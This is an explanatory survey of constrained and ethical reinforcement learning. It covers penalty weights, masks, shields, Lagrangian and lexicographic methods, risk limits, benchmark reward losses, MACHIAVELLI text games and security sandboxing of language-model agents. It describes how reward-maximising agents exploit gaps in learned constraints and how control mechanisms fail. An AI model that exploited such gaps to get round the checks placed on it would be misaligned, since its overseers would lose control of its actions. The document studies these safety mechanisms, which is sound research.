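*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation in which an agent has its own goal but should also rescue people from drowning. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56. The agent needed the highest weight when it had almost reached its goal and had to turn back for a rescue. A designer who tested the agent only from its usual starting point could easily choose a weight too low for that situation.

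The guarantee has three main limitations. First, the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, including how likely each action is to lead to each state, which is realistic for a small grid but not for a road. Second, like any penalty, the weight may be too small in a new environment. Third, an ethical policy may not exist. If the agent can save someone only by breaking a norm, no policy achieves both the best R_N and the best R_E, and the theorem does not apply.

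Neufeld used a simplified version of the method, with a single function for ethical behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended the method to several values in order of priority. Their agent learned to act in line with safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement stood for the agent's own task. It behaved differently when they changed the order.

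### A model of human choice

Ethical embedding removes the trade-off between the constraint and the reward. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, the paper that introduced MESC-IRL, Glazier and colleagues instead try to reproduce the trade-offs people make. They replace the bandit with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose.

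In their example, a student rates three lunches for taste and health. The salad gets 1 and 5, the burrito 5 and 1, and the vegetable pasta 2 and 3. At any moment the student thinks about only one criterion, taste 55% of the time and health 45%. Each dish's support changes by its rating on that criterion minus the average rating of the other two dishes. While the student thinks about taste, the burrito gains 3.5, the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta loses 1. While the student thinks about health, the salad gains 3, the burrito loses 3 and the pasta stays level. Support builds up over time, although earlier support gradually fades and similar dishes weaken each other. The student chooses when time runs out or when one dish has enough support.

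For the agent, the options are the available actions, and the two criteria are the policy that ignores the constraints and the policy that respects them. An action's rating on each criterion is the probability that policy assigns to it.

The psychological model can make a compromise the most likely choice when a weighted average can't. Suppose the reward policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the constrained policy chooses them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. A weighted average gives C, the compromise, a probability of 1/3 whatever the weights. A and B share the other 2/3, so one of them is always at least as likely as C. People tend to choose the compromise in such situations, and the model reproduces this.

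Glazier and colleagues compared three orchestrators on 100 random grids. For each grid, MESC-IRL learned the constraints from 200 demonstrations, and each orchestrator then completed 200 runs at each of 11 weight settings. The orchestrator based on the psychological model took shorter paths, violated fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties than the other two. Its behaviour was also closer to that of the demonstrators, especially when the constraint had a large weight.

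The comparison supports the psychological model less than it appears to. The "greedy" orchestrator takes the action with the highest value according to either policy. If the learned penalties are never negative, as the paper's definition requires, they can only lower an action's value, so this orchestrator always follows the policy that ignores the constraints. The weighted-average orchestrator draws its actions at random, so it sometimes makes poor moves. The psychological model adds up many moments of attention before it chooses, which probably removes much of that randomness. An orchestrator that always took the action with the highest weighted average would have been a fairer test.

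The results also don't show that the agent makes trade-offs like a human, because the demonstrations came from a program that followed the best policy. An agent that resembled the demonstrators was therefore close to optimal. Glazier and colleagues planned experiments with people as a next step.

### When behaviour counts as moral

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when we may call an agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what "right", "good" and "reason" mean across areas such as morality, law and self-interest.

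Knoks and Slavkovik treat the ordinary reward as the agent's self-interest. An action is good for the agent if it brings a positive reward, and right in terms of self-interest if it belongs to the policy that maximises total reward. But what serves the agent best may be morally wrong, so they hold that an agent needs a separate moral reward function before we can call its actions or policies morally right or wrong.

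The Pac-Man agent fails this test. The constrained policy maximises a reward that combines a penalty for eating ghosts with points for eating dots and winning. Under this reward, losing a game is about a quarter as bad as eating a ghost, although losing is not a moral failing. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest and gives no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral. They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues don't call the constrained policy moral, but think that they imply it is.

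The objection is correct about the learned reward, but a designer could meet it with a small change. The learned reward is the sum of four parts, and the designer could treat one of them, the penalty for eating ghosts, as a separate moral reward function. The constrained policy comes close to maximising that function, eating only three ghosts in 100 games. But a person would have to decide which parts are moral, because the demonstrations can't show this. MESC-IRL goes further towards meeting the objection because it subtracts the known reward and learns only the remaining penalty. That penalty may still include things that demonstrators avoided out of habit.

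Ethics shaping is harder to defend on these terms because its adjustments, though separate from the ordinary reward, depend on how the agent currently behaves. The same action can bring a large penalty early in training and none later, so the adjustments are not a fixed standard for judging that action.

Another possible reply is that people can judge behaviour without considering the agent's reward. If eating ghosts is wrong, we can count how many the agent eats. That may be enough for someone who only wants to prevent harm. But Knoks and Slavkovik also care about whether good behaviour carries over to new environments and whether the agent can justify it with a better reason than that it maximised its reward. Counting violations in one environment can't show either of these.

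A separate function doesn't by itself make behaviour moral either, since a function that penalised films about opera would have the required form. Knoks and Slavkovik claim only that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better it fits these concepts, not that their test is decisive.

They consider ethical embedding a better fit because it keeps the moral rewards separate and allows more than one. Their main criticisms are of the 2026 version with ordered values. That version counts achievement as an ethical value and can rank it above others, so the agent may learn to put its own task before a moral requirement. The original version avoids this because the agent's own task always comes last.

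A fixed order also ignores context. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise can outweigh someone's welfare when more depends on it and less harm is at stake. Alcaraz's competing arguments can represent such differences because the facts of each situation determine which arguments apply.

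## Limits that reward cannot buy off

If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of reward and a constraint penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the constraint. Designers can avoid this by treating the constraint separately. They can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, adjust the penalty until the agent stays within a set limit, or have the agent consider reward only after it has addressed the constraint.

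### Masks

A mask removes forbidden options from the agent's choice. If Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s, the agent picks

the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those not forbidden in s.

The size of the reward doesn't matter, because the agent never compares a forbidden option with an allowed one. If the list of forbidden options is correct, the agent commits no violations, even in the first round. This was true of the agent that had the exact rules in the film experiment.

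A learned mask is less reliable than its error rate suggests. Suppose a catalogue contains 300 horror films and the mask catches 99% of them, so three get through. An agent that picked films at random would rarely recommend those three, but an agent that maximises the ratings of a child who loves horror will learn that the child rates them highly and recommend them often.

A mask can also be so strict that it permits no options. The designer can prevent this by always allowing one option, such as "no dose" in the warfarin experiment. In tasks with several steps, however, an agent can run out of permitted options even with a correct mask.

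### Shields

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells, and a staircase begins at cell 10. At each step, the robot can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, up to a maximum of 3, then moves forward that many cells. If it accelerates from a speed of 2 in cell 4, it lands in cell 7, which is allowed by a mask that checks only the cell where the robot lands next. It then brakes to a speed of 2 and lands in cell 9, which the mask also allows. From there, even braking again takes it to cell 10. The robot could no longer avoid the stairs once it accelerated in cell 4, when they were still six cells away.

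Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, propose a program that blocks every action after which a violation might become unavoidable. It works out the safe states in advance:

1. Start with all states that are not themselves forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

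In the example, a state is the robot's cell and its speed. The first pass removes cell 8 at speed 3 and cell 9 at speeds 2 and 3. The second removes cell 7 at speed 3, because even braking there takes the robot to cell 9 at speed 2. The third pass removes nothing, so 32 of the 36 states remain. The shield blocks any action that leads out of this set. In cell 4 at speed 2, the robot may therefore brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate.

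An action's effect may also depend on things the agent doesn't control. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank must stay below 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in while none flow out, however unlikely that is.

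A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it works like a mask that also removes actions that would lead to violations later. If it acts after, it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, which also works for an agent that was trained without the shield. This second kind of shield has to stay in place permanently, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

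Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, and that the shield blocks no more than it must. Both results depend on a model of what the environment might do. The model can be rough, but it must not rule out anything that can happen. For the tank, it has to cover the flow of water but not the heater's energy use, which the agent learns by itself. If the tank leaks and the level falls faster than the model allows, the paper's shield stops blocking anything, because the algorithm counts every departure from the model as a win for the agent. A designer would probably want to add an alarm or an emergency stop for such cases.

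Shields are also hard to compute for large environments. Alshiekh and colleagues computed one for a nine-by-nine grid in two seconds, but *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) points out that checking every state-action pair in advance can take a huge amount of time and memory. Its method instead checks the states the agent could soon reach, while the agent is running.

### The Lagrangian method

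The Lagrangian method doesn't need a model of the environment. The agent learns from the costs it incurs, so it has to violate the constraint in order to learn about it. With J_R(π) for a policy's expected reward, J_C(π) for its expected cost and d for the budget, the method solves

max over π, min over η ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − η·(J_C(π) − d).

The number η is called the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough η makes the result as low as we like. If the policy is within the budget, the lowest result comes from η = 0, which leaves only the reward. The best policy is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

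*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Unlike an ordinary penalty, which a designer fixes in advance, the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the agent exceeds its budget. If violations become more rewarding, the multiplier rises too.

In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

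new η = η + K·(J_C − d), or 0 if this is negative.

K sets the speed of the updates. Suppose a recommender may show two forbidden films per hundred recommendations, K is 0.1, and the agent would settle at exactly two films if η stayed at 1. Training might begin like this:

| Round | η during the round | Forbidden films per hundred | Change in η | New η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
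| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4 | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

By the third round, the multiplier is already higher than necessary, but it keeps rising because the policy takes time to adapt and is still over the budget. In the fifth round, the agent is too cautious, and the multiplier falls slowly. By the time the agent is back up to two forbidden films, the multiplier will probably have fallen below 1, and the agent will exceed the budget again.

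In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw such swings, or a slow return to the limit after exceeding it, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They explain this behavior with control theory. The multiplier adds up all past excesses, so it peaks only when the cost has already fallen to the limit. To correct this, they add two terms to the multiplier. The first is proportional to the current excess. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would raise the new η in the first round from 0.8 to 1.6 and lower it in the fifth from 1.3 to 1.1, so η reacts sooner in both directions. The second responds to rising costs and can act before the agent reaches the limit.

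A faster update alone is not a good solution. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of benchmark tasks, a high K causes excessive oscillation. Stooke and colleagues found that raising K eventually removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

Mathematical guarantees for the Lagrangian method can hide these swings. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual proofs add up the differences between cost and budget over all episodes, so caution in one episode cancels out a violation in another. If a recommender with a budget of two forbidden films per episode alternates between showing four and showing none, its total excess is zero, although it breaks the limit in every second episode. Counting only the excesses puts it over by an average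 of one film per episode. The usual proofs also concern the average of all the policies tried during training, and the policy may still be oscillating when training ends.

In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller and colleagues dampen the swings by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and shrinking the multiplier slightly at each update. They prove that, for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, total violations then grow more slowly than the number of episodes, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero, though violations can still occur. They note that algorithms based on linear programming already had such guarantees, but explain that the Lagrangian method is often preferable for large problems.

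Researchers are still studying oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, tested so far only in simulations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier, so the limit applies in every state, not just on average. It finds that using separate multipliers makes oscillation worse, and adds a quadratic penalty to counter it.

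An agent may exceed its cost limit even at the end of training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found final costs above the limit in several of their tests. In one, the final cost was about 27 and the limit was 10. They used only one setting of Stooke and colleagues' controller, so better tuning might help. They describe Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design" and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

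### Lexicographic ordering

Lexicographic agents such as π-NoCCHIO compare actions by constraint violations first and use reward only to break ties, just as dictionaries sort words by the first letter before the second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version, in which the agent keeps the actions whose expected violations are within a tolerance τ of the lowest and picks the one among them with the highest reward.

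| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0.02 | 8 |
| C | 0.30 | 20 |

With τ = 0.01, only A remains. With τ = 0.05, the agent chooses B, even if C's reward is a million. With τ = 0.5, it chooses C. Some tolerance is necessary because the estimates are never exact. Without it, a meaningless difference in the fifth decimal place would decide the choice, and reward would almost never matter.

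The agent can use the tolerance again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the total loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this allows up to five more violations than the minimum, with later ones discounted. The minimum is guaranteed only if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which nobody knows in advance.

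Unlike a budget, this method doesn't require the designer to know what level of safety is possible. If chance makes a budget of zero violations impossible to meet, the agent can still aim for as few as possible. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a tolerance can also be relative, such as accepting a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. A relative tolerance is less useful for violations, because when the minimum is zero, it allows no extra violations.

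Strict priority can make an agent useless at its task. On a grid with unsafe squares, one of Skalse and colleagues' agents was the safest of those tested but earned no reward. But at a simulated road junction, all the constrained agents collided about as often as one that acted at random, while still learning to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though a designer who puts safety first might prefer an agent that stops and asks for help.

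The method doesn't protect anyone during training either. The proof for the version described here requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Kept at every step? | Kept during training? | Model required | Effect of a wrongly learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Yes, while permitted options remain | Yes | Which actions are forbidden in each state | The agent finds the most rewarding options that the mask missed |
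| Shield | Yes | Yes | Also where each action might lead | Wrong decisions many steps before the mistaken state |
| Lagrangian | No, only on average | No | None, but it needs the cost of each step | The wrong cost stays within the budget |
| Lexicographic | No, it minimises the expected total, up to the tolerance | No | None, but it needs the cost of each step | Small errors can override any amount of reward |

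Masks and shields give the strongest protection, but only against violations that their constraints specify. If a learned constraint placed the robot's staircase at cell 12 instead of cell 10, the shield would let the robot accelerate in cell 4 and fall. If it placed the staircase at cell 8, the robot would stop early. That is harmless here, but the mistake would last, like the overstated costs that Chirra and colleagues discuss. A Lagrangian agent with a budget above zero may still enter a wrongly forbidden cell now and then, so a teacher could correct the mistake.

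A film recommender needs only a mask, not a shield, because one recommendation never makes a later violation unavoidable. The mask can also block doubtful films until the parent decides whether to allow them.

### Rare but grave violations

A budget on average cost treats a common minor harm and a rare grave one alike if their averages match. Suppose a doctor gives a minor side effect a cost of 1 and a fatal one a cost of 1,000, and sets a budget of 0.1 per patient. Two treatment policies both use exactly this budget:

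| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Minor, in one patient out of 10 | Fatal, in one patient out of 10,000 |
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a cost above 0.5 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Average cost for the worst 1% of patients | 1 | 10 |

If Y earns slightly more reward, an agent with only this budget will choose it. One remedy is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10 and a permitted probability of one in 100,000, the constraint rules out Y and allows X. But with a threshold of 0.5 and a permitted probability of 1%, it rules out X and allows Y, the fatal policy. A chance constraint also ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold, so it treats costs of 1,000 and a million the same.

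Another reply is to limit the average cost across the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. For Y, the worst 1% of 10,000 patients are 100 people, one of whom dies, so their average cost is 10. A limit of 2 would rule out Y and allow X. Skalse and colleagues mention methods published in 2017 for both kinds of limit.

Either limit is difficult to check from experience, because even 1,000 simulated patients would probably include no deaths under Y. A shield doesn't depend on such evidence, because it blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. But it needs a model that includes the possibility of that violation, and here it would probably block every treatment.

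### Staying within limits while learning

For agents that can't train in a simulator, several results from 2026 give guarantees that hold throughout training and don't require a full model at the start.

The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with policies known to be safe and updates the set of policies it treats as safe as the agent learns. The paper proves that, with high probability, the original policies always stay in this set, so the agent always has a safe policy to use. However, it may reach a point where it can't explore further.

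*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead limits the size of each policy update. It uses a logarithmic barrier, a term in the objective that falls without limit as the agent approaches a constraint. Each update may use up at most half of a conservative estimate of the agent's distance from the constraint. If that distance is 8, later updates might reduce it to 4, 2 and 1, but never to 0. When the distance becomes very small, the barrier outweighs the reward and pushes the policy away from the constraint.

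The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the maximum chance of an error at each one. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00005, and a smaller δ generally requires more data per update. Stooke and colleagues note that barrier methods also typically assume the agent starts within its limits.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows limited violations in an initial phase. After that, with high probability, no policy the agent uses violates the constraint, so the total violation stops growing. But the initial phase may be very long. The bound on its length includes the fourth power of the number of steps per episode, multiplied by the square of the number of states and by the number of actions. For a nine-by-nine grid with eight moves and 20 steps per episode, this product is about 8.4 billion, before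 the remaining factors are included. A real agent may need far fewer episodes than this worst-case bound, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

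## What constraints cost in simulated tasks

A constraint usually lowers the reward an agent earns. The size of this loss depends on both the constraint and how well the agent learns to work within it, and most published figures combine the two effects.

### Measuring reward loss

The simplest measurement is to train the same agent with and without the constraint and compare the rewards. By this measure, the Pac-Man agent lost 24% of its score. Let R_free be the highest reward that any policy can earn without the constraint, R_safe the highest that any policy can earn within it, and R_agent what the constrained agent actually earns. Compared with the best unconstrained policy, the agent's loss is

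(R_free − R_safe) + (R_safe − R_agent).

The difference R_free − R_safe is the reward lost to the constraint itself, which no improvement in the agent can recover. The difference R_safe − R_agent is the reward lost to poor learning. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points if it may cross a lawn, and 70 after training with a rule against it. If the best route around the lawn earns 95 points, the rule accounts for 5 points of the loss and poor learning for the other 25. Attributing the full 30% loss to the rule would overstate its effect sixfold.

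Researchers can also compare an agent that learned the constraint with one that has the exact rules, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did. The difference in reward shows how much the agent loses by not knowing the rules precisely, but not how much it loses by following them, because both agents have to follow the rules. A third approach is to vary the budget or the trade-off weight and plot reward against violations. A 10% loss of reward may be a good result if every other method loses more at the same number of violations.

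In a one-step choice, a constraint lowers the achievable reward only when it forbids the best option, and the loss is the difference in reward between that option and the best permitted one. The warfarin constraint caused a large loss because withholding the drug earned no reward. An imprecise constraint can cause a larger loss because it may also forbid harmless options.

### The price of morality

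If a program has a complete model of a task, it can compute the best policies with and without the constraint, so there is no shortfall in learning. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, did this for a simulated car. They define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy:

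ψ = max over s of |V_moral(s) − V_free(s)|.

The car has to cross a city as quickly as possible. Speed limits are 25 mph on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways, and the car can drive at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. Each road has a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The researchers turned three ethical theories into constraints, which they describe as simplified:

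- Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. Their version forbids certain states, such as speeding.
- The theory of prima facie duties recognises several duties that can conflict. Their version penalises neglected duties and limits the expected total penalty.
- Virtue ethics asks what a virtuous person would do. Their version allows only actions that a model driver has demonstrated.

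The table shows the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Divine command: also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, penalty limit of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, penalty limit of 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
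| Duties, penalty limit of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Virtue: drive cautiously | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Virtue: also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The stricter divine command rule and the cautious version of virtue ethics reduce performance by the same amount. Under both, the car drives at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The loss therefore depends on which actions are ruled out rather than on the theory behind the rule.

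Avoiding highways and crowded places adds only about 2 percentage points on the third journey, but 72 on the second, where it nearly doubles the cost in time. The difference probably lies in the detours available. In the one example that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car takes five roads instead of three. (Their formal definition allows any action that appears in any demonstration, so adding demonstrations should never raise the price. The figures make sense only if the car had to satisfy both requirements at once.)

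The rows for duties show the trade-off between reward and violations. Each extra unit of permitted penalty saves about 1.4 percentage points on the first journey and about 0.9 on the third.

How people write a constraint can also affect how much reward the agent loses. Seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car to obey a rule that allowed one minor violation per journey on average. When they stated the rule as a constraint, every resulting policy was as fast as the rule allowed, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they adjusted the reward by hand, the work took 45 minutes on average, and most policies either broke the rule or drove more slowly than necessary. A badly chosen penalty can therefore reduce reward even when the program computes the policy correctly.

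### Robots that learn within a budget

Agents without a model of the task have to learn, and researchers in constrained reinforcement learning test such agents on shared benchmarks. The best known are OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, and the more recent Safety-Gymnasium. According to *CSPO*, Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks reward robots for moving forward and penalise excessive speed, while its navigation tasks reward them for reaching goals and penalise them for entering unsafe regions.

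Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a much faster benchmark of the same kind, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that ignores the cost, and compared it with seven methods that take the cost into account. Each method had ten training runs per task and a budget of 25 per episode. At the easiest level, the unconstrained agent exceeded the budget in six tasks:

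| Task | Reward without constraint | Cost without constraint | Best reward within budget | Loss, best method | Loss, basic Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal, avoiding hazards | 64.5 | 228 | 64.3 | 0.3% | 59% |
| Walk with two of six feet off the ground | 16.8 | 60 | 16.6 | 1% | 8% |
| Reach goals, avoiding hazards | 36.6 | 100 | 34.3 | 6% | 6% |
| Circle a point inside a boundary | 127.0 | 45 | 114.5 | 10% | 29% |
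| Reach a target with a robot arm | 205.9 | 85 | 176.6 | 14% | 51% |
| Run below a speed limit | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 55% | 55% |

In the running task, the agent is rewarded for behavior that the constraint forbids, which helps explain the large loss. When the robot only has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal, it can go around them. In one episode that Tomilin and colleagues show, the unconstrained agent cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent mostly avoided them and reached 31. At the hardest level of the circling task, the most rewarding orbit lies outside the boundary, and the best method within the budget earned 55% less reward than the unconstrained agent.

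The block-pushing task shows that much of the reward lost under a constraint can come from how the agent learns. The Lagrangian agent earned 59% less than the unconstrained one, but another method stayed within the same budget with almost no loss. In a separate test, changing a setting that limits how far each update can move the policy raised the Lagrangian agent's reward from 25 to 81, with its cost still at the budget.

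That is more than the unconstrained agent's 64.5. A constraint cannot raise the highest possible reward, because an unconstrained agent can use any policy that a constrained one can. The unconstrained agent had evidently not found the best policy either, and the researchers did not retune it. The second level of the goal-reaching task is an even clearer case, since the unconstrained agent earned 30 and the best constrained agent earned 73. How much the constraint lowers the highest possible reward is unknown in both tasks.

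The opposite problem occurs when every constrained agent does badly. At the hardest level of the walking task, the six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the ground. The best constrained agent earned a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 without the constraint. This may mean that the robot can't walk on two legs, or only that no agent learned how.

The percentage lost also depends on what the reward includes. In one task, a humanoid robot has to move under a low ceiling and receives one point per step just for staying upright, or 1,000 points in a full episode. At the second level, the best constrained agent earned 2,311 points and the unconstrained one 3,532, a loss of 35%. If those 1,000 points were left out of both scores, the loss would be 48%.

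Results also vary greatly between training runs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs per method, and about 22% with five. The method that did best with the robot arm averaged 176.6 over the ten main runs but 24.8 over three other runs with apparently the same settings. With the second average, the loss in the table would be 88% instead of 14%.

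How much reward changes with the budget also differs between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian agent with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. But *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that changing the budget barely affects reward in most of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks. One likely reason is that the budget only sets how many steps a robot may spend above the speed limit. Ten more fast steps in an episode of 1,000 add little distance, whereas a lower speed limit would slow the robot throughout the episode.

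*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) measures how much reward agents lose when they have to learn the constraint. It compares an agent given the true cost with agents that inferred the cost from feedback, all with a cost budget of 20. In three running tasks, the paper's own method earned 8–9% less reward than the agent with the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues' method earned 12–17% less. In a task with goals and hazards, the gap was under 1% for the paper's method and 75% for Chirra and colleagues' method, which used only 8.2 of its budget, consistent with its tendency to overstate costs. In two other tasks, even the agent with the true cost earned almost no reward, so a small gap there would not show that an agent had learned the constraint well.

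### Moral choices in text games

Speed limits and hazards have little moral content, so researchers have used text games with labelled actions to study harmful acts more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Jiminy Cricket in 2021, and Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI in 2023. MACHIAVELLI has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for acts such as deception, stealing and killing. Both teams used classifiers that judged actions to steer agents during training.

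Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered agents only after training. They first trained an agent to maximise points in each of ten games, then combined its choices with those of a classifier that recognises one type of violation:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × (agent's probability) + α × (classifier's probability).

Agents are guided only by points at α = 0 and only by the classifier at α = 1. The researchers compared these agents with the "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work, an agent penalized for harmful acts during training. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are relative to those of an agent that acts at random.

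| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| True labels, violations minimised | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones in ethical behaviour. The violation counts support this, but the agent steered at α = 0.5 lost 47% of its points, while the agent with the artificial conscience lost 7% and committed only slightly more violations.

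The total count is a somewhat unfair measure of the new method, because each steered agent targeted one type of violation and the table averages over all of them. The steered agents did better on the types they targeted. For example, intent to harm fell from 172 to 75 at α = 0.5, while the artificial conscience reduced it to 114. Steering also doesn't require retraining, which matters if different users want different limits. But it may replace one violation with another. Steering away from killing can go along with more deception, probably because the alternative in the games is often a milder wrong.

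The agent with the true labels minimises violations and ignores points, so its score of 13.1 may be far below what a moral player could achieve. It therefore doesn't show how many points an agent must give up to act morally. The same applies to the agent at α = 1, which scored no better than random play. An agent that chose the most rewarding action among the permitted ones would be a more informative comparison.

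The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% in one MACHIAVELLI game while keeping 76% of the unconstrained reward.

### Language-model agents under imposed rules

Language-model agents now do work such as programming, often under rules about what they may access. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) at the company Accomplish AI measured how much such rules hinder the agents. They gave 12 agents the same 89 command-line tasks with and without security restrictions, three times each. The strictest policy allowed access to only a fixed list of websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced these rules, so the agents could not choose to break them.

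All 12 agents completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest drop, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. But Grok 4.5 also cost 167% more to run, compared with 21% more for Claude Sonnet 5.

Davidovich and colleagues then looked for solutions that complied with the policy. They found them for 82 tasks and concluded that the other seven had none. On those 82 tasks, the loss fell to 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 and 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. About two thirds of Grok 4.5's loss therefore came from the seven impossible tasks, compared with about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's.

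Most of the remaining loss came from tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the policy. For the 50 tasks where it still worked, the average success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Agents rarely gave up early. More often, they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In the two tasks that the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds.

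Some of the measured loss came from an error in the tests. In one task, agents had installed a tool in a folder that the test did not check. When the researchers corrected the test, the success rate under the policy rose from 0% to 81%. The agents also learned of the restrictions only when an action failed, so agents that know the rules in advance might waste less effort.

More precise rules may interfere less with an agent's tasks. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates detailed policies for language-model agents. Across four models and 20 tasks, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with these policies and 45 without any. A coarser list of permitted actions led to worse results for three of the four models. When the detailed policies blocked a task, it was often because the system had written them without seeing the agent's working environment and had made wrong assumptions about the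 data or the steps required.

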